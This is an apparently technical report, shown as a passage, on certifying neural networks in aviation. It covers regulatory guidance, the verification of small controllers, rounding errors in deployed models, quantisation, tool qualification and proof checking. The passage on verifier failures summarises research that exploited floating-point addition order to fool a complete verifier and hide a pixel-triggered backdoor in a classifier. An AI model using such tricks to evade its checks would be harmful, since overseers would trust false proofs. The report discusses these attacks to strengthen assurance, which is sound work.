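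Formal methods seem at least as relevant to LM-12, because most verifiers check stability. However, LM-12 covers the whole ODD, and proofs around individual test images leave nearly all of a camera's ODD unproved. EASA's remark about local evaluations is still accurate for vision networks, but it is now out of date for networks with a handful of inputs, because verifiers have proved properties over the entire bounded state space of small controllers.

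EASA's definition of the ODD allows the permitted range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, so an applicant can exclude impossible inputs, such as sea-level air pressure at 10,000 metres, from formal verification. Someone still has to specify the permitted region precisely. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) introduces a table-based language for this, because developers have no further guidance on defining an ODD, and applies it to a collision-avoidance system that uses networks for compression.

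A later objective, LM-16, covers the completeness of this verification. The applicant has to evaluate performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", but EASA does not state how many tests each pair needs. For the six runway parameters listed earlier, an applicant could claim this coverage with little more than 20 approaches that include every pair of values, but ruling out a miss rate of one in 1,000 for every pair would take at least 20 × 3,000 = 60,000 approaches.

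### From guidance to rules

The Concept Paper is guidance, not regulation. EASA applies it to individual certification projects through special conditions, according to its *AI Roadmap 2.0*. The UK CAA draws on the same approach in its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*.

In November 2025 EASA began to turn the framework into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness that respond to the European Union's AI Act. Its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), also lists acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. The proposal covers systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) and systems that cooperate with them (Level 2). It includes both supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which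 does not, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

The rules are not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not answered the comments as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

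Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which EASA published for comment on 3 June 2026, adds three topics to the technical scope: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic; and Level 3 systems, which may operate with the human user at a distance or absent (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning fits LM-09 poorly, because a controller trained this way normally has no set of correct answers to be tested against. An applicant would need a different measure, such as the controller's success rate over simulated flights.

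EASA has not changed its view of the evidence. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

### The draft standard and the exclusion of DAL A and B

An industry standard could give both authorities a common method, as DO-178C does for conventional software. SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), they described its seventh draft to the FAA. The first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before the model enters service, and only functions up to DAL C. It excludes information security and human factors.

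Under the draft, a model is acceptable if it meets the required performance thresholds. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. A detector that misses one runway in 2,000 can therefore count as correct if its requirement allows one in 1,000. Unlike conventional software practice, this approach includes known errors in the safety argument, but the threshold then has to come from a sound analysis of the whole aircraft function.

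The target date for publishing ED-324 has slipped from June 2026 to 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was still aiming for June 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues also gave mid-2026 as the date. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists its next meeting for 7 December. Supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning are planned for June 2027.

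According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA had worried that the standard would come too late to support its rulemaking. EASA was right to worry, because comments on the first proposed rules closed nine months before the standard's new target date.

EASA's initial limit matches the standard's. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will at first accept only constituents without DAL A or B items. They add that EASA does not allow a lower level just because the network is one part of a larger system. If EASA applied this strictly to networks with monitors, an applicant could not use a verified monitor to lower a network in a DAL A function to DAL C. The committee behind the standard, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B.

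SAE International and EUROCAE defend the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. This caution is reasonable for a runway detector, because nobody can test it to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour or prove that it recognises runways. It is harder to justify for a network with five inputs and a proof over its whole ODD. A limit based only on the DAL applies equally to both, although the available evidence differs greatly. Even the small network's proof covers only the properties that engineers have stated, so a DAL A approval would also need an argument that those properties are enough.

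### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. When an applicant proposes a function that raises a new certification question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, which records the agreed means of compliance for that project. The FAA wants to begin with low-criticality functions and models that do not learn after deployment.

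It objects that the ED-324 standard concentrates on the development process and does not address the deployed model enough. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a model that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the definitions, and the last column lists the methods discussed so far that could supply the evidence.

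| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Comparison with labelled data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its ODD | Proofs, searches for failures |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | Tests on an independent sample |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Confidence bounds, conformal prediction |
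| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Stability proofs, randomised smoothing |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Coverage of the ODD |

Most of these properties can be measured on a finished model, so a tool's output is easier to use as evidence for them than in an argument about the development process. For example, a stability proof directly supports the claim that a model meets a sensitivity requirement. But data completeness concerns the data developers used, so it can't be assessed from the model's weights alone.

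The FAA counts outputs inside the ODD as intended behaviour and outputs outside it as unintended. Under this definition, the failure of Boeing's collision-avoidance network to turn away from an oncoming intruder is intended behaviour if the encounter lies inside the ODD. The failure would then have to show up as an error, and an average over all encounters could hide it. An applicant should therefore state such cases as separate requirements and try to prove that the network meets them.

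### Recommended Cruise Level

Collins tried the FAA's approach on Recommended Cruise Level (RCL), a function that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. The function only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, so it is rated DAL D. Collins and the FAA chose this function to work out what new evidence a neural network needs without exposing flights to much risk.

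Collins began with a white paper on three subjects:

- the network's design, intended use and ODD;
- the training data, how engineers had collected and selected them, and the training procedure with its tools and parameter choices;
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network was not given looser requirements for being only one component of a larger piece of software.

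Bezzecchi and colleagues present the project as showing that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms. One of them, Cofer, works for Collins, so the account comes partly from the applicant. The issue paper is good evidence that an applicant and the FAA can agree on what to show for a learned function, but agreement on a method comes before approval of a product. The white paper also described the data and the training in detail, so even in the FAA's own leading example, the applicant supplied evidence about the development process.

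RCL also avoids the hardest problems. The network imitates an existing algorithm, so engineers can calculate the right answer for any input and generate as many new test cases as they want. A runway detector has no reference algorithm, and its errors may matter more than a poor choice of altitude.

In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals under EASA's special conditions by the end of 2025. In its September 2026 paper, EASA described assistance to aircrew as one application the industry is exploring.

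### Overarching Properties

RCL settled the question for one function. The FAA and NASA are considering a more general alternative to existing standards, called Overarching Properties. An applicant argues that a product has three properties, and may choose how to support each argument:

- **Intent.** The behaviour that engineers have defined is correct and complete compared with what the users want.
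- **Correctness.** The product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity.** Any part of the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored report by a team from GE Aerospace and GE Vernova, applies this approach to a hypothetical DAL A system. The system lines up an aircraft's nose with the runway centre line after touchdown. Networks use images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's position and heading relative to the line, and the flight management system and autopilot steer. Misleading estimates from the combined cameras could be catastrophic.

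Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because nobody can divide a network into required and unrequired parts. Paul and colleagues therefore treat the software component as a whole and list the ways it can fail. They require each failure to be addressed, either in the component's own requirements or in those of the equipment that receives its output. For instance, an input filter rejects images unlike the training data, so the component gives no estimate instead of a wrong one. A missing estimate is also dangerous if all three cameras lose the line at once.

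For errors that get through the filter, Paul and colleagues require the flight management system to announce a failure when the three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check would not catch glare or a worn centre line that misled all three in the same way, because the estimates would agree. The argument also depends on a complete list of failures. They acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for systems in real environments, and this is a serious gap at DAL A.

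The three properties belong to the finished product, but some of the evidence for them comes from the development process. Paul and colleagues set conditions on the training process and the training data. For example, they require the training data to cover all known non-adversarial variations of the input that can affect the output. They also want the team that checks the final component to use data that the developers never see.

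The method prescribes no tool or procedure. A proof from a verifier could support Correctness, but the applicant would have to persuade the authority that the proved property matters and that the tool can be trusted. The report is research, not FAA policy, and it outlines an argument for DAL A without supplying the evidence needed to complete it.

### When the history of a model matters

EASA's strongest argument is that the strength of a test result depends on how the developers obtained the test data. Suppose a detector finds the runway in all 3,000 approaches of a test set. If the approaches are independent and new to the network, the zero-failure rule gives a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If 2,000 of them also appeared in the training data, only 1,000 count, and the limit rises to 0.3%. Assessors can't reliably detect this overlap from the finished network, so they have to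 rely on the developers' records.

The FAA can answer that good development records do not guarantee a good model. A team could meet every objective on data management and training and still produce a network that turns the aircraft the wrong way in one kind of encounter. Only examining the network itself will reveal the problem.

How much the development history matters depends on the kind of evidence. A correct proof that a small network has some property across the whole ODD holds however developers trained the network, so training records add nothing for that property. For a network that imitates an algorithm, as in RCL, an assessor can generate new test cases and doesn't need to trust the developers' test set. For a runway detector, the main evidence is a measured error rate, and how far it can be trusted depends on where the images came from. The authority therefore has to audit the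 data or keep its own test set, which developers never see.

### What would settle the dispute

Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects. If both authorities assessed the same component, they could record which evidence changed a decision and which repeated what they already knew. They would also find out whether one set of evidence can satisfy both. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that, without agreement, applicants may have to do the certification work twice, at a cost that could keep the technology out of aircraft.

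A controlled comparison would go further by having several teams build the same runway detector, some under full learning assurance and others with only basic records. An authority would test every finished model in the usual way, then run each on recorded approaches from airports and seasons that no team had seen. If the models built under full learning assurance did better on the new approaches than their ordinary test results predicted, EASA's emphasis on the development process would be justified. If the ordinary tests predicted the results equally well for both groups, most of the extra documentation would add little.

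Such a study would be large but feasible. Distinguishing a miss rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 independent approaches, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could test all the models on the same recordings. The study would also need enough teams in each group that one unusually good team could not decide the outcome.

Service experience could answer the question for functions up to DAL C. By the zero-failure rule, a hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could support the DAL C target in one failure-free year, but they would need 100 such years for the DAL B target and 10,000 for DAL A. A good record at DAL C therefore can't justify lifting the exclusion of A and B. Proofs over the whole ODD might justify lifting it for small networks, but neither authority has yet described evidence that would justify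 it for vision networks.

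## Whether a result about the trained model holds for the software on board

An authority approves the software on board, but engineers usually gather evidence on an earlier version. A verifier analyses the trained model as an exact formula, and most tests run it on a workstation. The aircraft carries the inference model, which engineers may have exported to another file format, stored with its numbers rounded to fewer digits, and compiled for a different processor. A proof that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" near an intruder is useful only if the property still holds after these steps.

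### Why the order of additions matters

A 32-bit floating-point number stores 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers are therefore 8 apart, and adding 1 changes nothing:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A unit in a network may add up thousands of products, and the cores of a graphics processor may finish their parts of the sum in a different order on each run, which can change the rounded total. Some processors also multiply and add in a single step and round once, while others round twice. Two computers can therefore produce different results even if each produces the same result on every run.

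Predictable code generation removes the variation between runs. ACETONE, an open-source generator, translates a network's description into plain C code, which fixes the order of every addition. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, ran such code on an embedded PowerPC processor and switched off the compiler's optimisations, which might have rearranged the arithmetic. On 2,000 test cases, the outputs differed from those of the trained model by at most 0.0000007. The code still rounds, so its outputs are not exactly those assumed in verification.

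Engineers can limit the rounding error of a sum without knowing the order. If a unit adds n products wᵢaᵢ, and u is the largest relative error of one rounding, then, barring overflow and extremely small numbers,

error ≤ [n·u / (1 − n·u)] · (|w₁a₁| + … + |wₙaₙ|)

for every order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻²⁴, so the error in a sum of 1,000 products is at most 0.006% of their combined size. In 16-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻¹¹ and the limit rises to 95%, which is useless. Actual errors are usually far smaller because they partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on that.

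### Networks that passed verification and still failed

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can falsify a verifier's claims. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and proceeded as follows:

1. Dim a test picture until the verifier only just declares the network's answer stable.
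2. Ask the verifier for the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different answer.
3. Make tiny random changes to the result, of about two ten-millionths of the brightness range, until the answer flips.

The experiment tested 64 pictures on each of five implementations of the same arithmetic, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. The answer flipped in 82 of the 320 cases, and every implementation failed at least once. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of these. Because the search steers each picture to the edge of what the verifier can prove, the 82 cases don't indicate how often such failures would occur in service.

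Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks that exploit the order of addition. One unit computes ω − ω + 1 for a huge number ω. The result is 1 if the 1 is added last, as in the running network, but it can be 0 if the verifier's solver adds in another order. They tested 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and the verifier, MIPVerify, gave the wrong answer every time. They then used the trick to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. A slightly brighter pixel in the top left corner would trigger it. Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect other attacks to be possible.

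Attacks like this require control over the weights, so they mainly concern applicants who buy a network from a supplier. For untampered networks, the best evidence comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), which examined a certifier that had been formally proved correct, but only for exact arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, false certificates existed only for input changes of between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual sizes, between 0.14 and 0.3, a search around every certified test picture found none.

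Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, the subtraction leaves rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 pictures, but the search showed that 24 of those certificates were false. The same change to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish the harmless networks from the altered ones.

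### Verifiers that allow for rounding

Most leading verifiers assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and Marabou among them. PyRAT rounds its intervals outward, which protects its own calculations from rounding error.

Ladner and colleagues, who organise VNN-COMP, changed its rules in 2026 because of such discrepancies. They now run every reported counterexample in one fixed version of the same software. If the output breaks the requirement only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that reported it keeps its points, but the counterexample does not refute another tool's proof. They concede that the status of such borderline cases can depend on the implementation.

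Murray's own method adds a term for rounding. An ordinary certificate of this kind uses a number L, the most that the winning class's lead over a rival can change per unit of change in the input. If the lead at a picture is m, the answer is stable for every change up to size r when m > L·r. Murray requires

m > L·r + e

where e bounds the rounding error at the picture itself and at every input within r of it. The calculation takes a few milliseconds per picture on a laptop. For 32-bit arithmetic, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies falls from 95.40% to 95.17% on the digits. On small colour photographs it falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measuring the network's actual rounding errors in advance raises it again to 27.52%. In 64-bit arithmetic nothing is lost, and in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing.

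For a small network in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is manageable. If engineers can show that it shifts an output by at most 0.001 anywhere in the input set, they can meet a required limit of 1.5 by proving a limit of 1.499. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing this margin, because an unusual network may need a much larger one. Murray's theory does not cover fused operations or the special-purpose arithmetic of accelerators, which are common on the hardware that vision networks need.

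An alternative is to verify the program itself, with its actual number formats and order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems. In its basic configuration, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 correctly and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 correctly but reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo reported ten false properties as true, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. At these success rates, the approach suits small pieces of network code better than whole networks.

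### Quantised networks

To save memory and time, engineers often quantise a network, storing its weights as small integers. With 8 bits, weights between −1 and 1 become multiples of 1/127, so rounding changes each by up to 0.0039. A unit with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 could then be off by 3.9 if all the errors had the same sign. By the formula above, 32-bit rounding could put the same unit off by at most 0.06. A proof about the original weights may therefore not hold for the quantised ones, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) cites studies in which verification results for floating-point networks did not carry over.

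Quantisation also helps verification, because integer addition is exact as long as no sum overflows, so every processor gives the same result whatever order it adds in. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as a remedy for this reason. The proof must then cover the quantised network, including the rounding after each layer, so engineers should quantise before verifying.

### Showing that properties survive conversion

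EASA's Concept Paper asks applicants to identify every conversion or optimisation after training and to validate its effect on the model's behaviour and performance (implementation objective IMP-04). Applicants must also verify that none of these steps has adversely altered the model's defined properties (IMP-06), and EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal methods.

Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, propose a method called semantics preservation to meet these objectives. Engineers first calculate the trained model's margin under each performance limit. Then they check that conversion changes the outputs by less than that margin.

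Their first example is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error on the test data is 0.053 and the limit is 0.07. If conversion moves no output by more than 0.017, the average error can't exceed the limit. Other measures leave less room. The strictest is the share of the variation in weight that the estimates explain, which allows a shift of only 0.008. A second network, which estimates the loads on the aircraft, allows 0.015. The largest shifts they observed were these:

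| Number format | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Load estimator (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, PowerPC | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | 0.02, fails | 0.01, fails |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01, fails |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fails | 0.03, fails |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03, fails | 0.1, fails |

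The two load-estimator results of 0.01 count as failures although they are below the limit, perhaps because the paper omits further digits. Valot and colleagues did not test 8-bit integers, which are common in quantised networks, but the trend suggests that they would fail here.

The same paper distinguishes four levels at which engineers can specify a network for conversion. The first gives only the mathematics. The second adds the number formats and what happens on overflow, such as when an 8-bit integer holding 127 is increased by 1. The third fixes the order of every operation, and the fourth assigns each operation to the hardware. At the fourth level the two versions agree bit for bit and need no margin, but reproducing a training framework so closely takes a lot of work. The common exchange format ONNX covers the first level with some gaps and does not define overflow. None of the open-source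 code generators supported the weight estimator's main type of layer, so the engineers rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a commercial tool for safety-critical software.

Valot and colleagues measured the largest shift on test data but did not prove it for all inputs, which is the main weakness. The weight estimator stayed within its margin on all 4,288 test samples. If the samples are independent and represent operation, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the estimator exceeds its margin on fewer than 0.07% of inputs. That is adequate for an average error, but a proved property needs a limit on the shift that holds for every input in the set. If a network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, that score must also be lower than the next lowest by more than twice the permitted shift, because one may rise while the other falls.

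A verifier can limit how far the converted network's output may differ from the trained network's by treating the two as one larger network that outputs the difference. Murray notes that existing tools for this assume exact arithmetic in both networks, so engineers would have to add a bound on rounding error.

Conversion is a smaller problem for statistical evidence, because engineers can run the test set on the aircraft's own hardware. If that is too slow, they can use

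P(inference model wrong) ≤ P(trained model wrong) + P(the two disagree)

Engineers can check whether two networks disagree on a picture without labelling it. If the networks agree on 300,000 independent unlabelled pictures, replacing one with the other adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the error rate, at 95% confidence. Engineers who use sample pictures to choose the integer scales must keep those pictures out of the test set.

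### What DO-333 requires of a proof

DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, allows a formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the applicant must justify that the method is sound. The applicant must also state and justify every assumption. Most network verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so an applicant who ignores rounding has not met DO-333. Some tests on the target computer are still necessary, because no analysis of a model can show that the hardware behaves as the model assumes.

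Programming mistakes and rounding inside a verifier can both produce wrong answers like those at VNN-COMP even if the method is sound, so justifying the method is not enough to trust the program.

### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C requires tool qualification when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. It also sets the tool qualification level (TQL), from 1 (the strictest) to 5. DO-330 lists what the applicant must show at each level.

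| Use of the tool | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks the software, and its result also justifies omitting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It only checks the software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator or quantiser belongs in the first row, because a mistake in it can introduce an error into the aircraft. Qualifying one to TQL-1 is nearly as demanding as developing DAL A software. An applicant can avoid qualifying the tool by verifying the converted network itself, which IMP-06 requires anyway.

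A network verifier usually belongs in the last row, or in the second if its proofs also replace other work. At TQL-5, the applicant defines what the tool must do in the project and tests that it does, without examining how its developers built it. Such tests are weak evidence that a verifier's proofs are correct, because a verifier that wrongly proved one property in 1,000 would still have an 83% chance of answering all 186 ACAS Xu problems correctly.

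### Proofs that a second program can check

Applicants can instead have every result checked. A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. For a proved property, the verifier has to produce a certificate, a record of the proof steps that a simpler program can check.

For the small network from earlier, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the claim is that y never reaches 1.5 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The certificate has one entry for each of two cases. When x₁ ≥ x₂, y equals x₁ − x₂, so y − x₁ + x₂ = 0. A counterexample would also need y ≥ 1.5, while x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0 always hold. Adding these three inequalities gives y − x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5, a contradiction. The entry only has to list the number to multiply each constraint by before adding. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever linear constraints contradict each other. The checker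 does the additions and confirms that the cases cover every input.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that using a checker helps because only the checker has to be trustworthy, not the verifier. In DO-178C terms, the checker verifies the verifier's output, so the applicant could argue that only the checker needs qualification. However, the checker has to be more reliable than the verifier, and the one built into the verifier Marabou also uses floating-point arithmetic.

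Exact arithmetic makes checking much slower. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker with a formally verified core. On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, it averaged 106 seconds per proof, while Marabou's own checker averaged 0.05 seconds. Its developers attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen for ease of verification, and they have not yet proved the whole checker sound.

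Certificates also grow very large because verifiers record many intermediate results that the final proof never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) traces which results each step depends on and deletes the rest. Its best method makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification takes 7% to 20% longer.

The same group's newer verifier writes certificates in a standard format that an independent program, Carcara, checks in exact arithmetic. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) tested the verifier on 180 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 90 minutes each. Using 16 processor cores, it settled 155 and proved the property in 110 of them. Proofs took an average of about ten minutes to find and 17 to check, whereas α,β-CROWN finishes many ACAS Xu proofs in about two seconds without producing a certificate.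 Carcara confirmed 98 of the 110 proofs and ran out of time or memory on 11. The remaining proof had a gap. Certification projects last years, so half an hour per property is acceptable for networks of this size.

Isac and colleagues report that over 99% of their proofs are valid. That figure excludes proofs that Carcara could not finish and properties that the verifier settled in preprocessing, for which it writes no certificate. Counting those, Carcara confirmed 88% of the claimed proofs. The results were worst on the small control networks of the cersyve benchmark. An applicant relying on the verifier alone would have accepted all ten proofs claimed there, but only six passed the check, while two had gaps and two were invalid. There was a wrong answer behind one of the gaps, and the certificate showed which cases could contain the mistake.

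A certificate confirms that the reasoning about a set of constraints is correct, but not that the constraints describe the network on the aircraft. Isac and colleagues leave proofs for the preprocessing step, which simplifies the constraints before the search, to future work. Their proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so an applicant with a valid certificate still needs evidence about rounding and conversion.

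### Qualifying a statistical tool

If a sound verifier reports that a false property is true, it has a defect. A statistical tool that calculates 95% confidence limits, however, will report too low a failure rate for up to one test sample in 20 even when it works correctly. Qualification can show that the statistical tool achieves its stated confidence, but it can't guarantee that any single result is correct.

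Engineers can test a tool that calculates upper confidence limits on failure rates by using simulated components whose failure rate they know. For example, they could simulate 10,000 test campaigns of 3,000 trials each, with a true failure rate of one in 1,000. A tool that uses the exact binomial calculation should report a 95% upper limit below the true rate in about 500 campaigns. One that uses the normal approximation would do so in about 2,000 and fail the test. The test should cover the range of failure rates and sample sizes that the project will use, since the approximation works well when failures are common and a tool that uses it could pass a test limited to those cases.

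The remaining 5% chance that a false claim passes belongs in the safety assessment. It accumulates over several claims, as it does when developers test several versions of a detector. If an applicant makes 20 independent claims, each needs 99.75% confidence to keep the chance that any false one passes to 5%. This doubles the number of failure-free trials needed for each claim from 3/p₀ to 6/p₀.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that newer solvers with probabilistic guarantees also lack certificates. For a simple failure count, a second program could repeat the calculation from a log of the test cases, the expected answers and the network's outputs. It is harder to check how engineers chose the cases. If they fix the selection rule and the random seed before the test, an assessor can draw the same sample again and confirm that nobody left out the failures.

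## Criteria for selecting methods and tools, applied to three components

A checked proof or a carefully calculated confidence limit helps an applicant only if it supports a claim that matters for approval. Applicants therefore need a way to match methods to claims. Two publications from May 2024 come closest to providing one, but they leave open how much evidence is enough for a given DAL. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, regulators had still not issued guidelines by February 2026 on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

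### The MLEAP project

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project to find practical means of compliance with its learning assurance objectives, but the project's conclusions do not bind the agency. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells a formal verification tool for neural networks. Between 2022 and 2024, it tried methods on three functions: transcribing air traffic control radio, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and compressing the ACAS Xu tables.

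The project's selection grid covers only methods for judging whether a data set is complete and representative. A complete data set covers the whole operational design domain, and a representative one contains conditions in the proportions that occur in service. The researchers discussed more than 80 methods and chose about 20 for testing. *MLEAP*, the project's summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes the grid as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. The researchers identified more than 15 factors that influence the two qualities and found no method that isolates even some of them, so an expert has to interpret every result. EASA (2024) reports that the team tried four ways of representing recorded speech as numbers and that none captured its meaning.

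Galibert and colleagues also describe a conflict between the two qualities, because a network needs extra examples of rare cases to learn them, but adding those examples distorts the proportions of the data. Developers can avoid much of the conflict by adding the extra examples only to the training set and keeping the test set in proportion.

Some data sets are too small for any of these methods to help. The lightning-damage data set had 28 pictures for training, 6 for validation and 3 for testing. Even if a detector got all three test pictures right, its true miss rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

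The results on generalisation are more useful for choosing a method. The full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), applies four theoretical bounds on the generalisation gap to all three functions. The lowest of the four values for each function were these:

| Function | Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage detection | 7 million | 2,250 | 15 |
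| Speech transcription | 310 million | 810 | 7 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

An upper bound of 7 on an error rate is uninformative because the rate can't exceed 1. The ACAS Xu bounds are tight because each small network was trained on more than 13 million table entries. But developers hardly need these bounds, since they have the complete table and can compare the networks with every entry. A small average error doesn't guarantee the right advisory. EASA points out that the scores of different advisories can be very close. If the two lowest scores differ by 1%, opposite errors of just over 0.5% are enough to swap their order.

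Galibert and colleagues rate formal, statistical and empirical methods for assessing stability and robustness. The empirical methods include field trials and expert review. They call both formal and statistical methods "suitable" for showing that a trained model is stable, although a formal method gives a proof over a region and a statistical method gives a measured rate. They link methods to criticality only once, when they remark that empirical methods may serve for applications of low criticality.

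EASA's presentation of the project's results lists the stability objective, LM-12, as having a low risk of being difficult to implement. One of the project's experiments suggests otherwise for images. A formal tool analysed a crater-recognition classifier on 1,312 pictures. At its more precise setting, the tool proved the answer stable for 92% of the pictures when every pixel could change by one step of brightness, but for only 12% when every pixel could change by two. The presenters ask whether this reflects a real weakness or a limitation of the method. An incomplete verifier can't settle this, so engineers would have to follow it with a search for counterexamples or use a complete tool.

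### NASA's list of evidence

Agogino and colleagues list the minimum evidence they consider necessary on the operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. Several of their recommendations help an applicant choose a method.

They recommend checking that a set of requirements is realisable, meaning that for every permitted input, some output satisfies all of them. Suppose one requirement forbids strong turns when an intruder is far away, and another demands a strong turn when it is closing fast. No network can satisfy both for an intruder that is far away and closing fast. An automatic check would find the contradiction before anyone trained a network or ran a verifier.

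A classifier can't be stable everywhere, because its output must change at the boundary between two classes. A stability requirement therefore needs an exception near such boundaries. Otherwise, a verifier will report counterexamples there even when the network is classifying correctly.

Another method on the list, model counting, lies between proof and testing. Engineers translate the trained network into a C program, convert the program and a property into a logical formula, and count the inputs for which the formula is true. This gives the exact share of inputs that satisfy the property, without sampling. To turn that share into a failure rate, engineers must still assume how often each input occurs.

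Agogino and colleagues state that they did not consider how to determine criticality or how much evidence is sufficient at a given level. They say only that testing on samples may be enough where a failure has low criticality. They had also not yet applied the whole list to one real system. Doing so would show where the items overlap and what they cost.

### Ten criteria

The following criteria synthesize the evidence on the five approaches, and no authority has adopted them. Each includes a test for ruling out a method. The questions that are easiest to answer come early.

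1. **Source of randomness.** Chance can enter through training, the inputs in service, execution on the hardware, or random draws that the component makes itself. Reject a method if the claim concerns a source that the method holds fixed or ignores. For example, the average error over 20 training runs isn't the error rate of the one network on the aircraft.
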